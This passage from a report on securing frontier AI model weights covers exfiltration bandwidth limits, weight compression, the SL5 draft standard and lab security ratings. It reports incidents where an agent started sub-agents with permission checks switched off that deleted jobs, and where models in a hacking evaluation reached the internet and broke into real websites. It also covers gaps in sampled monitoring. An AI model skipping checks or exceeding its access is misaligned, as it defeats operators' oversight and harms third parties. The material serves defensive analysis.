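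Unusual behaviour is also harder to interpret in a training cluster. Guo and Tomlinson describe silent data corruption, in which a defective chip gives a wrong answer without reporting an error. Many defective chips pass the manufacturer's tests. If a training run starts producing strange numbers, the cause could be one of these chips, a software bug or sabotage, and engineers may need days to find out which.

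An enterprise security team that suspects a server will often disconnect it at once. Doing the same on a training cluster can interrupt the whole job. In the earlier example of 100,000 accelerators at $3 an hour, a four-hour stop costs $1.2 million. If three in four alarms are false, the company spends an average of $4.8 million on stoppages for every real intrusion it finds. This is cheap compared with losing a $5 billion model, but the engineer on duty has to accept a certain cost to prevent a theft that may not be happening.

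The Foundation proposes an agreed list of AI-specific incidents, including stolen weights, poisoned checkpoints and manipulated training data, with a response plan for each. A plan could settle in advance who has the authority to stop a run and how much evidence that person needs.

### Signals that escape from the equipment

Physical security at an ordinary data centre mostly means locks, guards, cameras and visitor records. But working electronics give off faint electromagnetic signals, and their power use changes with the calculations they perform. In a side-channel attack, someone measures the signals or the power use to infer a secret. IAPS thinks today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against such attacks.

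An attacker would be more likely to use this method to get an encryption key than to copy a model directly, because a common type of key is 32 bytes long, while a model's weights can fill thousands of gigabytes. A thief who already had an encrypted checkpoint could then use the key to read it.

SP 800-53 includes controls to stop information leaking through electromagnetic emissions, but NIST leaves them out of its low, moderate and high baselines. One of these controls bases protection on the information's security category or government classification. A private company's model weights usually have no government classification, so the stricter rules don't apply automatically. The Foundation finds that data centre standards rarely recommend enough protection against emissions except for classified work.

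This gap matters much more for a site that must withstand the strongest states than for a company worried about criminals, because attacks that exploit it usually take specialised equipment and skill. New NIST guidance may not close the gap soon. Guo and Tomlinson cover only the computing environment and leave the buildings, power, cooling, suppliers and staff to separate work.

### What the usual standards still do well

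The existing standards are still worth following, because attackers can get into an AI company with a stolen password or an unpatched software flaw, just as they can at any other company. Multifactor login, prompt updates, limited privileges and careful control of changes make this harder.

Anthropic's ASL-3 protections, introduced in May 2025, included more than 100 security controls. Anthropic described many of them, such as two-person approval and lists of permitted software, as best practices from other security-conscious organisations. A company that spent its money on shielded walls but neglected these measures would be easy to steal from.

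Standards also let outsiders check a company's promises. A customer can ask for a SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate instead of inspecting every site. But the company can largely choose which systems and controls the assessment covers, so a clean report may reveal little about its network fabric or model checkpoints.

The Foundation for American Innovation wants to keep SP 800-53 and add an overlay for AI training. IAPS recommends a dedicated standard that begins with current best practice and later adds levels strong enough to stop states. Governments could then require a given level when they buy AI services or allow chip exports, and insurers could use the levels to set premiums. This would give companies a commercial reason to improve security, which matters because some of the harm from a theft would fall on others.

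### How long it takes to copy a model

In one respect, a training cluster is easier to defend than an ordinary data centre. A thief can do a lot of damage with a few megabytes of passwords or medical records, but a frontier model's weights are far larger. As IAPS points out, nobody can memorise them or recite them over the phone. If every network link out of the cluster is slow enough, copying the weights out will take so long that the owner has a good chance of noticing.

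The time required is

time = file size ÷ transfer rate

A model with one trillion parameters, or weights, takes up 1 terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) if each parameter uses one byte. A fast connection of 10 gigabits a second carries 1.25 gigabytes a second, so it can transfer the model in about 13 minutes. At 1 megabyte a second, the transfer takes nearly 12 days.

The size depends on numerical precision, which is the number of bits used to store each weight. Developers often train at two bytes per weight, but a model may still work well with one byte or half a byte. The last row of the table is for a full checkpoint, which contains much more than the weights.

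| What is copied, for one trillion parameters | Size | At 10 gigabits a second | At 1 megabyte a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights at half a byte each | 0.5 TB | 7 minutes | 6 days |
| Weights at one byte each | 1 TB | 13 minutes | 12 days |
| Weights at two bytes each | 2 TB | 27 minutes | 23 days |
| Full training state at 16 bytes per parameter | 16 TB | 3.6 hours | 185 days |

Rack2Cloud, a trade blog, breaks down the 16-byte figure for a model with 175 billion parameters. The working weights take 350 gigabytes and the gradients another 350. The software also keeps a more precise copy of the weights, plus two running averages per parameter that it uses to decide how far to adjust them. Each of these three takes 700 gigabytes, bringing the total to 2.8 terabytes, eight times the size of the working weights. A company can reduce this to about 2.45 terabytes by not saving the gradients,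 since the next training step calculates new ones.

A thief who only wants to run the model does not need the rest. A thief who wants to continue the training exactly where the owner stopped would also want the running averages, but could restart less smoothly without them. The defender therefore has to base the limit on the smallest useful copy of the model.

That copy may be much smaller than the file the owner uses. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) estimate that attackers could shrink weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss of quality. A two-terabyte file would become 20 to 125 gigabytes, which would take between six hours and a day and a half to transfer at 1 megabyte a second. The evidence is stronger for the factor of 16, which they tested on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. For greater compression of large models,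 they rely partly on how closely the restored weights match the originals, which doesn't guarantee that the model works equally well.

### Setting the limit

In May 2025, Anthropic described its limits on outgoing traffic as preliminary. Its systems could detect and block unusually heavy traffic that might be a copy of the model weights. The company expected to eventually lower the limits enough that a thief would struggle to finish copying the weights before someone noticed. To introduce the limits, Anthropic also had to find out where its data was going, which helped it detect other problems.

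Brown and colleagues use a simple model to show why time matters. If the defender has a fixed chance p of detecting the theft each day, and the transfer takes T days, the thief finishes unnoticed with probability

(1 − p)^T

With a 5% chance of detection each day, a 12-day transfer succeeds about 54% of the time. Making the link ten times slower stretches the transfer to 120 days and cuts the chance of success to 0.2%. This assumes that the defender stays equally vigilant and the thief can't find a faster route.

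Slower links also inconvenience the people and programs that use the model. At about four bytes per token, a limit of 1 megabyte a second allows 250,000 tokens a second, enough for 5,000 sessions that each produce 50 tokens a second. If attackers compressed the weights a hundredfold, the company would have to cut the limit to 10 kilobytes a second to compensate, which is enough for only 50 sessions.

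Text is easier to compress than weights, so the defender can recover some of this capacity by compressing outgoing text. A tenfold reduction would turn the 50 sessions into 500. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) proposes a stricter arrangement, in which the most capable model answers a weaker one using only a few bits at a time. The weaker model then writes the full text for the user, so very little data has to leave the machines that hold the stronger model.

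A limit on outgoing data is useful only if it covers every way out. IAPS lists the main networks, the management networks and covert channels as possible routes for stolen weights. A company could limit its main internet connection and still leave a faster one open for maintenance. If software enforces the limit, an intruder who controls that software can raise it, so the strictest proposals build the limit into hardware.

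### What a limit cannot stop

A network limit does not stop someone from carrying a storage drive out of the building. One small drive can hold the one-terabyte model, so the company also needs searches, cameras and control over who can connect equipment. Encryption helps if the thief can't get the key.

A limit on outbound bandwidth cannot protect training methods, because they take up too little data. Even the 2,000 pages that Linwei Ding took from Google would cross a 1-megabyte-per-second link in about six seconds as plain text.

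Limiting outbound traffic doesn't stop distillation either, because distillation uses answers that the model is supposed to send out. Ten billion tokens of answers amount to about 40 gigabytes, which would take 11 hours to send at 1 megabyte a second. A company has to look at who is asking and what they ask, not just the total amount of traffic.

Limiting outgoing data also does not stop incoming attacks, such as poisoned training data, a malicious update or a command to switch off the cooling, because none of these requires weights to leave the cluster.

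### The SL5 draft standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with laboratories, data centre companies and government specialists, published the most detailed design for such a site in March 2026. In this draft, Thiergart and colleagues focus on measures that take years to prepare, such as new buildings and chip features. They want laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding they need it. They wrote the draft as an overlay on SP 800-53, the form the Foundation for American Innovation recommends.

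The design puts model development on a network with no outside connections. This would be impossible for a model that customers query over the internet, but the design is mainly meant for a company whose AI systems are close to doing AI research by themselves. Such a company might earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it.

This network contains weight enclaves, smaller isolated areas where machines train, fine-tune and run the protected models. Every program must pass tests and carry an approved digital signature before it can run in an enclave, and nobody can write and run code there interactively. AI systems can run their research experiments in restricted areas of the wider network, where the rules are looser.

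Hardware limits how quickly data can leave an enclave, even if an intruder controls the software. To save capacity, a company could summarise its results before sending them out or remove the model's step-by-step reasoning from its answers. This defence assumes that the model is much larger than the outputs the company needs to send, which may not hold if thousands of AI researchers are producing text around the clock. If it doesn't hold, other controls are necessary.

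RAND thinks operators could already use proven technology to build highly secure sites for running finished models, with fixed software, few connections and restricted physical access. Testing and signing every software version would slow down training much more than running a finished model, because researchers constantly revise their training code, while a finished model can run on software that rarely changes.

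#### Encrypted accelerators

In the draft, data is encrypted when it reaches an accelerator. The chip decrypts it internally, does the calculation, and encrypts the result before any other part of the server can read it. Traffic between accelerators is encrypted too. A thief who takes over the server or taps a cable would therefore get only unreadable data.

This is a big change from the advice for supercomputers, which allows for internal encryption being impractical. It also depends on chips that may not arrive in time. NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators, for example, rely on a protected area of the server's main processor to isolate their memory, but Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to control that isolation itself. They cite Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that doesn't require trust in the main processor.

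Encryption alone doesn't protect the weights, because a compromised server might send the accelerator a series of operations that are each permitted but together reveal them. The accelerator would need to check the whole sequence, or run only larger programs that engineers have already verified. Laboratories have to ask chip makers for these features years in advance.

#### Shielded buildings

The building rules come from US government standards for rooms that hold secret intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier that blocks sound and radio signals, and power equipment keeps spies from learning anything through the electricity supply. The rules allow windows only where a safety code requires them, and they ban wireless devices, cameras and microphones. People enter through a small space between two locked doors so nobody can slip in behind them.

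Applying this to a training cluster is a large engineering job. At a site such as Fairwater, thick pipes carry hot liquid out of the building, and each has to pass through the wall without leaving a gap in the protection. The paper leaves open whether each enclave needs its own building or only a shielded room or rack.

In an earlier talk, Thiergart argued that AI companies couldn't simply copy government practice, because most engineers would refuse to move to a data centre in the desert and dividing research into very small compartments would slow it too much. The draft partly addresses these problems by letting secure offices elsewhere, such as in San Francisco, join the isolated network. Each office must meet the same physical rules, and its connection passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic.

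#### Checking hardware and data

Operators would keep an inventory of their suppliers, use approved manufacturers and inspect critical parts for tampering, sometimes with X-rays. They would also test a sample of accelerators to confirm that the security features work. Testing a small sample could catch a faulty design or a badly altered batch, but it might miss sabotage limited to a few chips. If 20 of 100,000 accelerators were altered, testing 1,000 at random would miss all of them about 82% of the time.

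The draft treats outside data as another kind of supply. This data goes to a physically separate area, where software screens it for poisoned examples and other malicious content before it can enter the network. People then review the suspicious items, or at least a sample of them.

The amount of data makes filtering difficult. If a filter flagged just 0.1% of 100 trillion tokens, people would have 100 billion tokens to review. One person reading 400 tokens a minute for eight hours a day would need more than 1,400 years. Thiergart and colleagues admit that current filters aren't good enough against sophisticated attackers, and don't know whether research will produce better ones in time.

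### Whether training can spread across several sites

The paper also leaves open how tight the limits on outgoing data should be, whether suitable accelerators will be available, and whether a company can credibly certify its own buildings without a government inspector. Companies may need the government's help with certification, as with vetting staff. The most awkward question for laboratories is what happens to training that uses several sites at once.

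Companies already build training clusters that span several sites because one location may not have enough power. Guo and Tomlinson cite Microsoft, which links its sites with dedicated fibre-optic cables so that they can train a model together almost in real time. These long connections give spies more places to intercept traffic.

The SL5 draft restricts each weight enclave to one facility and forbids direct network connections between enclaves. Any transfer above the outgoing limit must travel on encrypted storage devices. Ordinary training could not work this way. A gradient contains one number for each weight, so at one byte per number, a trillion-parameter model's gradient is also a terabyte. Sending it once at 1 megabyte a second would take 12 days, but a 90-day run with 500,000 updates needs a new exchange about every 16 seconds.

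Thiergart and colleagues offer a speculative alternative in which sites could do reinforcement learning separately and exchange gradients on physical devices once a day, or about 90 times in 90 days. Each site would have to work alone for much longer between exchanges, and the researchers don't know whether the resulting model would be as good. The couriers and their storage devices would also become targets, though a thief would still need the encryption keys.

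Several layers of encryption might make long-distance connections safe enough against the strongest states, which would allow looser rules, but this is still an open question. If encryption is not enough, a laboratory that wants this level of protection may have to train its best model at a single site, despite the greater risk from sabotage.

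## How well the leading laboratories are protected now

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews place OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level RAND designed to stop crime syndicates and insiders. Stopping the standard operations of a leading cyber state would take SL4.

### The December ratings

The newspaper attributed the ratings to two unnamed people familiar with the matter, according to the Reuters account in The Jerusalem Post, *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*. Reuters couldn't confirm the story, and neither company immediately answered its questions. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the White House's National Security Council and has examined the two laboratories' security, as saying they were "not even fully at Rand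 SL-3".

Anthropic disputed how the assessments were characterised, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems (Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*).

The objection to the rating's precision is fair, because an assessor without inside access may miss defences that a company keeps secret and rate it too low. The assessor may also miss badly configured servers or approvals that staff give without checking, and rate it too high. "At or just below level 3" is therefore an informed estimate rather than the result of an inspection.

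But the objection doesn't affect the more important finding, that neither company can reliably stop an attack by a capable state. Anthropic says much the same about itself.

### What Anthropic says about its own defences

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists three kinds of attacker that its ASL-3 protections are not meant to stop. The first is state programmes that specifically target the company, for example by recruiting an employee or combining flaws in a new way. The second is about ten non-state groups that have the resources or backing of a state and could develop attacks using zero-days. The third is sophisticated insiders, a contested category that includes people with lasting access to systems that process the weights.

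This probably explains part of the rating. RAND's third level of attacker includes an insider with significant access, so a company could fully meet ASL-3 and still not meet all of SL3's requirements.

The report also describes ten of the company's main controls.

| Control | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | Make copying the weights slower and easier to notice |
| Approval by a second employee | Keep one compromised person or account from opening the weights alone |
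| Approved software only on staff devices | Block malware, however it arrives |
| Hardware security keys | Defeat fake login pages |
| Approved devices only | Keep other computers from logging in to systems that hold weights |
| Cloud storage restrictions | Keep anyone from saving weights outside the protected area |
| Hourly login for privileged cloud accounts | Shorten the time for which a stolen login works |
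| Separate networks | Slow an intruder who starts in a less sensitive system |
| Central monitoring | Combine logs and flag unusual patterns |
| Checks on network location | Reject sensitive operations from outside approved networks |

The security keys, approved devices, hourly logins and location checks mainly protect against stolen credentials. An engineer with a valid key, using an approved computer on an approved network, passes all four. Against that engineer, the company depends mostly on second approvals, storage restrictions, limits on outgoing data and monitoring.

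Anthropic's ten controls may also amount to fewer than ten independent layers. RAND calls for two independent layers at SL3 and four at SL4, where "independent" means that a flaw in one layer doesn't weaken the others. If several of the controls rely on the same cloud provider's software, one zero-day in that software could defeat all of them. The published descriptions are too short to show how many of the ten would still work after such an attack.

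The August report covers the same ten controls, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the 186-page document. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without saying which. In February, it marked a redaction only in its note on second approvals. Anthropic may have found more weaknesses since then, or it may have become more careful about publishing them.

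Sophisticated insiders and states with new zero-day attacks remained out of scope in August. Anthropic added that no frontier developer, itself included, can yet stop them. This is strong evidence about Anthropic, because a company has little reason to exaggerate its own weakness. It is weaker evidence about competitors, because Anthropic presumably can't inspect their systems and its own weakness looks less serious if they share it.

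Anthropic also expects the problem to get harder. Its weights run on a growing number of machines that belong to providers with varying security. Its models are improving faster than its defences. And as the company makes distillation and anonymous use more difficult, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

### Break-ins and missed warnings

In September 2026, researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, used Anthropic's Claude to help them break into OpenAI. They were taking part in a bug-hunting programme, in which a company invites outsiders to look for flaws (Rao, 2026, *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*). CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) took the case as a sign of how vulnerable frontier laboratories are.

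A team of three is much smaller than the ten experienced professionals in RAND's third grade of attacker, so the case fits a rating slightly below SL3. It fits only loosely, because getting into a company's systems falls far short of copying its weights. The case also counts partly in OpenAI's favour, because companies that invite such attacks learn about their flaws before a criminal uses them.

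Anthropic's worst published lapses were in detection. In one, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start more agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted many jobs. No monitoring system covered the employee's AI use or the agents. Staff found out only because the jobs disappeared.

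Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete its own jobs and made a mistake, but has no record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents from skipping the checks, but its monitoring of AI use on sensitive clusters still has gaps. A human intruder who took over an unmonitored agent could have done the same damage deliberately, or done something harder to detect.

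Where monitoring exists, it may cover only a sample. Anthropic monitors 25% of the most consequential actions by its common coding agents, but only 0.2% of some other internal traffic in which models use tools. If an agent misbehaves in 100 requests, a random sample at the lower rate has an 18% chance of including at least one of them. With 1,000 such requests the chance rises to 86%, but the monitor must still flag the behaviour as suspicious.

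A separate failure occurred during tests of the models' hacking skills. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times in one evaluation and broke into real websites in three incidents. The first incident happened in April. Anthropic started reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The office of US Representative Casar complained in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught the problem.

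Anthropic has called the incidents partly "a failure of operational security". They took place in test environments, and the company presumably watches the storage that holds its weights more closely. But it missed an attack on outside websites for three months, long enough for a thief to copy a one-terabyte model seven times over a link limited to 1 megabyte a second.

In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It judged that the errors posed no significant safety risk given that model's capabilities, but that the same rigour would not be enough for much more capable models.

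### Guarding offices and staff

The laboratories have recently put more effort into stopping spies. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation into these measures. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Aristedes Mahairas, a former FBI official, has led its corporate security since August 2025, and its board includes Paul Nakasone, who once ran the National Security Agency. OpenAI calls the protection of its technology, data and people a matter of national importance.

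Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for jobs that involve watching its own staff. It also has a national security advisory council, whose members include a former deputy director of the CIA.

These measures protect training methods more than weights, because the weights are in data centres far from the offices. For example, a turnstile in San Francisco does not restrict a technician who has access to the servers in New Carlisle.

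Before its shares began trading in November, Anthropic warned investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs and would probably continue to do so. It also warned that states and competitors might pressure employees after they joined. The first warning is stronger evidence than most in such filings, where companies tend to list every conceivable risk, because it describes something that has already happened and investors can sue over false statements.

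The December ratings cover only OpenAI and Anthropic. *Closing the AI Security Gap* estimates that frontier AI companies as a group are at roughly SL3. Meta has hired intelligence veterans, but that doesn't show whether it is above or below that level. Anthropic may look less secure than its competitors mainly because it publishes more about its failures.

### How far outsiders can check

A company that fully discloses its weaknesses helps attackers, so some secrecy is unavoidable. Companies usually deal with this by letting a trusted outsider see the private version. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used non-public material to review part of Anthropic's February report. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low.

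That review covered AI systems automating research and didn't assess the security of the weights, but it suggests that an outside reviewer can see private material and still disagree in public. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to hold the company to its public mission, can request an external review of the risk report. According to thezvi, it had not requested one for the August edition.

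Anthropic has tried to align its security broadly with SOC 2, ISO 27001 and the AI management standard ISO 42001, though an audit provides evidence only about the systems it covers.

Test attacks provide better evidence, but they can't prove that a site is safe from states. In the earlier example, an attacker who spends $100 million attacking a $5 billion training site breaks even with a 2% chance of success. To be 95% confident that the chance is below 2%, a company would need 149 independent test attacks that all failed. At $10 million each, the budget of one OC4 operation, the tests would cost about $1.5 billion. Ten failed attacks would show only that the chance of success is probably below 26%.

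A reviewer therefore has to examine the design as well. With full access, the reviewer could check whether a hardware limit covers every route out of the cluster, or how many people can approve a transfer of weights. These questions have definite answers, and the reviewer could publish a rating without revealing the details.

### What stronger protection costs

Rosen told the Financial Times that better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and restricting what employees can access. These measures would slow the development of new models. RAND warned in 2024 that if AI advanced rapidly, adequate security would need immediate investment well beyond what companies were on course to make.

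The buildings and equipment are expensive, though perhaps not compared with a frontier cluster. If shielding, guards and special hardware added 5% to the estimated $47.2 billion cost of Colossus 2, they would cost about $2.4 billion. A 90-day delay in opening the site would cost about $2 billion, since its hardware loses about $22 million in value each day.

Slower research could matter more. Suppose signed software, physical transfers of data and stricter separation of staff slow a laboratory's progress by 10%. It then falls 1.2 months further behind competitors that haven't changed each year. Only four or five months of progress separated the ten best models of late 2025, so a laboratory with the best model could fall to the level of the tenth in about four years. With a 25% slowdown, that would take about a year and a half.

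The size of the slowdown is the main uncertainty, and it depends partly on how many people have to work under the strictest rules. Nobody has run a frontier laboratory this way, so the slowdown can't be estimated from past experience.

### Why competing companies delay

A laboratory can compare the progress it gives up with the lead it might lose to a thief. If a theft would wipe out a lead of L months, and stronger security lowers the yearly chance of theft by d, the company saves d × L months a year on average. A slowdown of s costs it 12 × s months. Security therefore protects the company's lead only if

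d × L > 12 × s

The table assumes that stronger security cuts the yearly chance of theft by 20 percentage points.

| Lead over the thief | Average lead saved per year | Largest slowdown worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.6 months | 5% |
| 6 months | 1.2 months | 10% |
| 24 months | 4.8 months | 40% |

Companies have the least reason to protect themselves when the race is close. A laboratory that is three months ahead has little to lose from theft but much to lose from slowing down to improve security. The incentive is weaker still because a slowdown helps every rival, whereas theft helps only the thief and whoever receives the model. Companies also have little reason to count the harm that theft does to everyone else.

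If all the leading US laboratories accepted the same restrictions, none would lose ground to another. But each would do better by waiting for the others to accept them first, so a voluntary promise is fragile. A legal requirement would solve this within the US, but it wouldn't bind Chinese laboratories, which would catch up by 1.2 months a year if every US company slowed by 10%.

Such a rule would also have to cover every company with a comparable model. If five laboratories each have a 5% chance of losing their weights in a year, the chance that at least one does is about 23%. Making four of them perfectly secure would still leave a 5% chance, and a state that could choose its target would concentrate on the fifth.

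### Whether SL5 is premature

Laboratories have reasonable grounds for not spending heavily on SL5 now. The accelerators it needs are not yet fully developed, and RAND's experts couldn't agree on whether any system would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Today's models will be out of date by the time the special buildings are finished. Companies serve their released models from many sites, so an isolated training cluster wouldn't protect those models' weights. Laboratories that three outside researchers can break into might gain more from completing SL3.

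In August, Anthropic rated the risk as low for all four of the main dangers it assesses, including misaligned models and biological weapons. These ratings offer some support for the view that protecting a model from the strongest states isn't worth a large loss of progress, which would be true if a stolen model couldn't do much more harm than a public one.

These ratings leave out offensive hacking, which isn't one of the four threats in Anthropic's policy but is probably the ability for which an intelligence service would most want the weights. The ratings also apply to models under the company's control, with its monitoring and classifiers in place, and a stolen copy would have neither safeguard.

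The best argument for starting early is that shielded buildings and suitable chips take years to prepare. If a laboratory waited until its models could do most AI research by themselves, and then took two years to prepare, it would spend that time guarding its most valuable model with protections designed to stop criminals. Faisal notes that Dario Amodei has already warned of progress towards AI systems that improve themselves.

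A company could prepare for SL5 now and leave the strictest working rules until a model justified them. It could order chips with the right features, design its next building so that it can be shielded, and count the people who need access to weights, all without slowing this year's research much. Operating at SL5 today may well be premature, but the case for preparing is much stronger, because the preparation is a smaller burden than the delay it avoids.

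Anthropic publishes a roadmap of planned security improvements. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi points out that the company treats the items as "public goals" rather than commitments. This lets it adapt the plan, but also postpone measures when competition is intense.

### What governments require

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to give both the model and its physical infrastructure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". The Act doesn't tie "adequate" to a RAND security level. A voluntary code of practice gives more detail and calls for companies to write a safety and security framework. METR (2025) has published an example framework that developers may copy freely.

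A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for securing unreleased weights. This makes their commitments enforceable but doesn't set a minimum level of attacker that a company must be able to stop. A developer might comply by stating honestly that its framework doesn't cover attacks by nation-states.

Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the laboratories "should frankly be required to do a lot more". She thinks they spend too little on security given the dangers they describe. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed legal obligations for frontier developers. A common rule could still be a good idea even though a company that already pays for good security has a commercial reason to want its rivals to pay too.

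Any rule needs a standard to refer to, and none is yet established for AI data centres. No company can meet SL5 yet, so a law could set SL3 as the minimum now, set a deadline for SL4, and require an independent reviewer to confirm each step. Deadlines would also give chip makers and builders a reason to invest before a laboratory places its first order.

Governments could help in ways that companies can't pay for. Rosen wants them to share classified threat assessments and lend specialists to the laboratories. A security team that knows which suppliers a foreign service has penetrated can inspect those suppliers' parts first.

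Official help does not guarantee safety, however. On the same day as the Financial Times story, the New York Times reported that hackers linked to China were suspected of breaching several US agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. They allegedly used Artex, an AI-powered tool that can attack many organisations in quick succession. Reuters couldn't verify this report either, and China has denied such accusations in the past. If the report is correct, organisations with cleared staff, classified networks and decades of experience failed to keep out the kind of attacker that the laboratories exclude from their own threat models.
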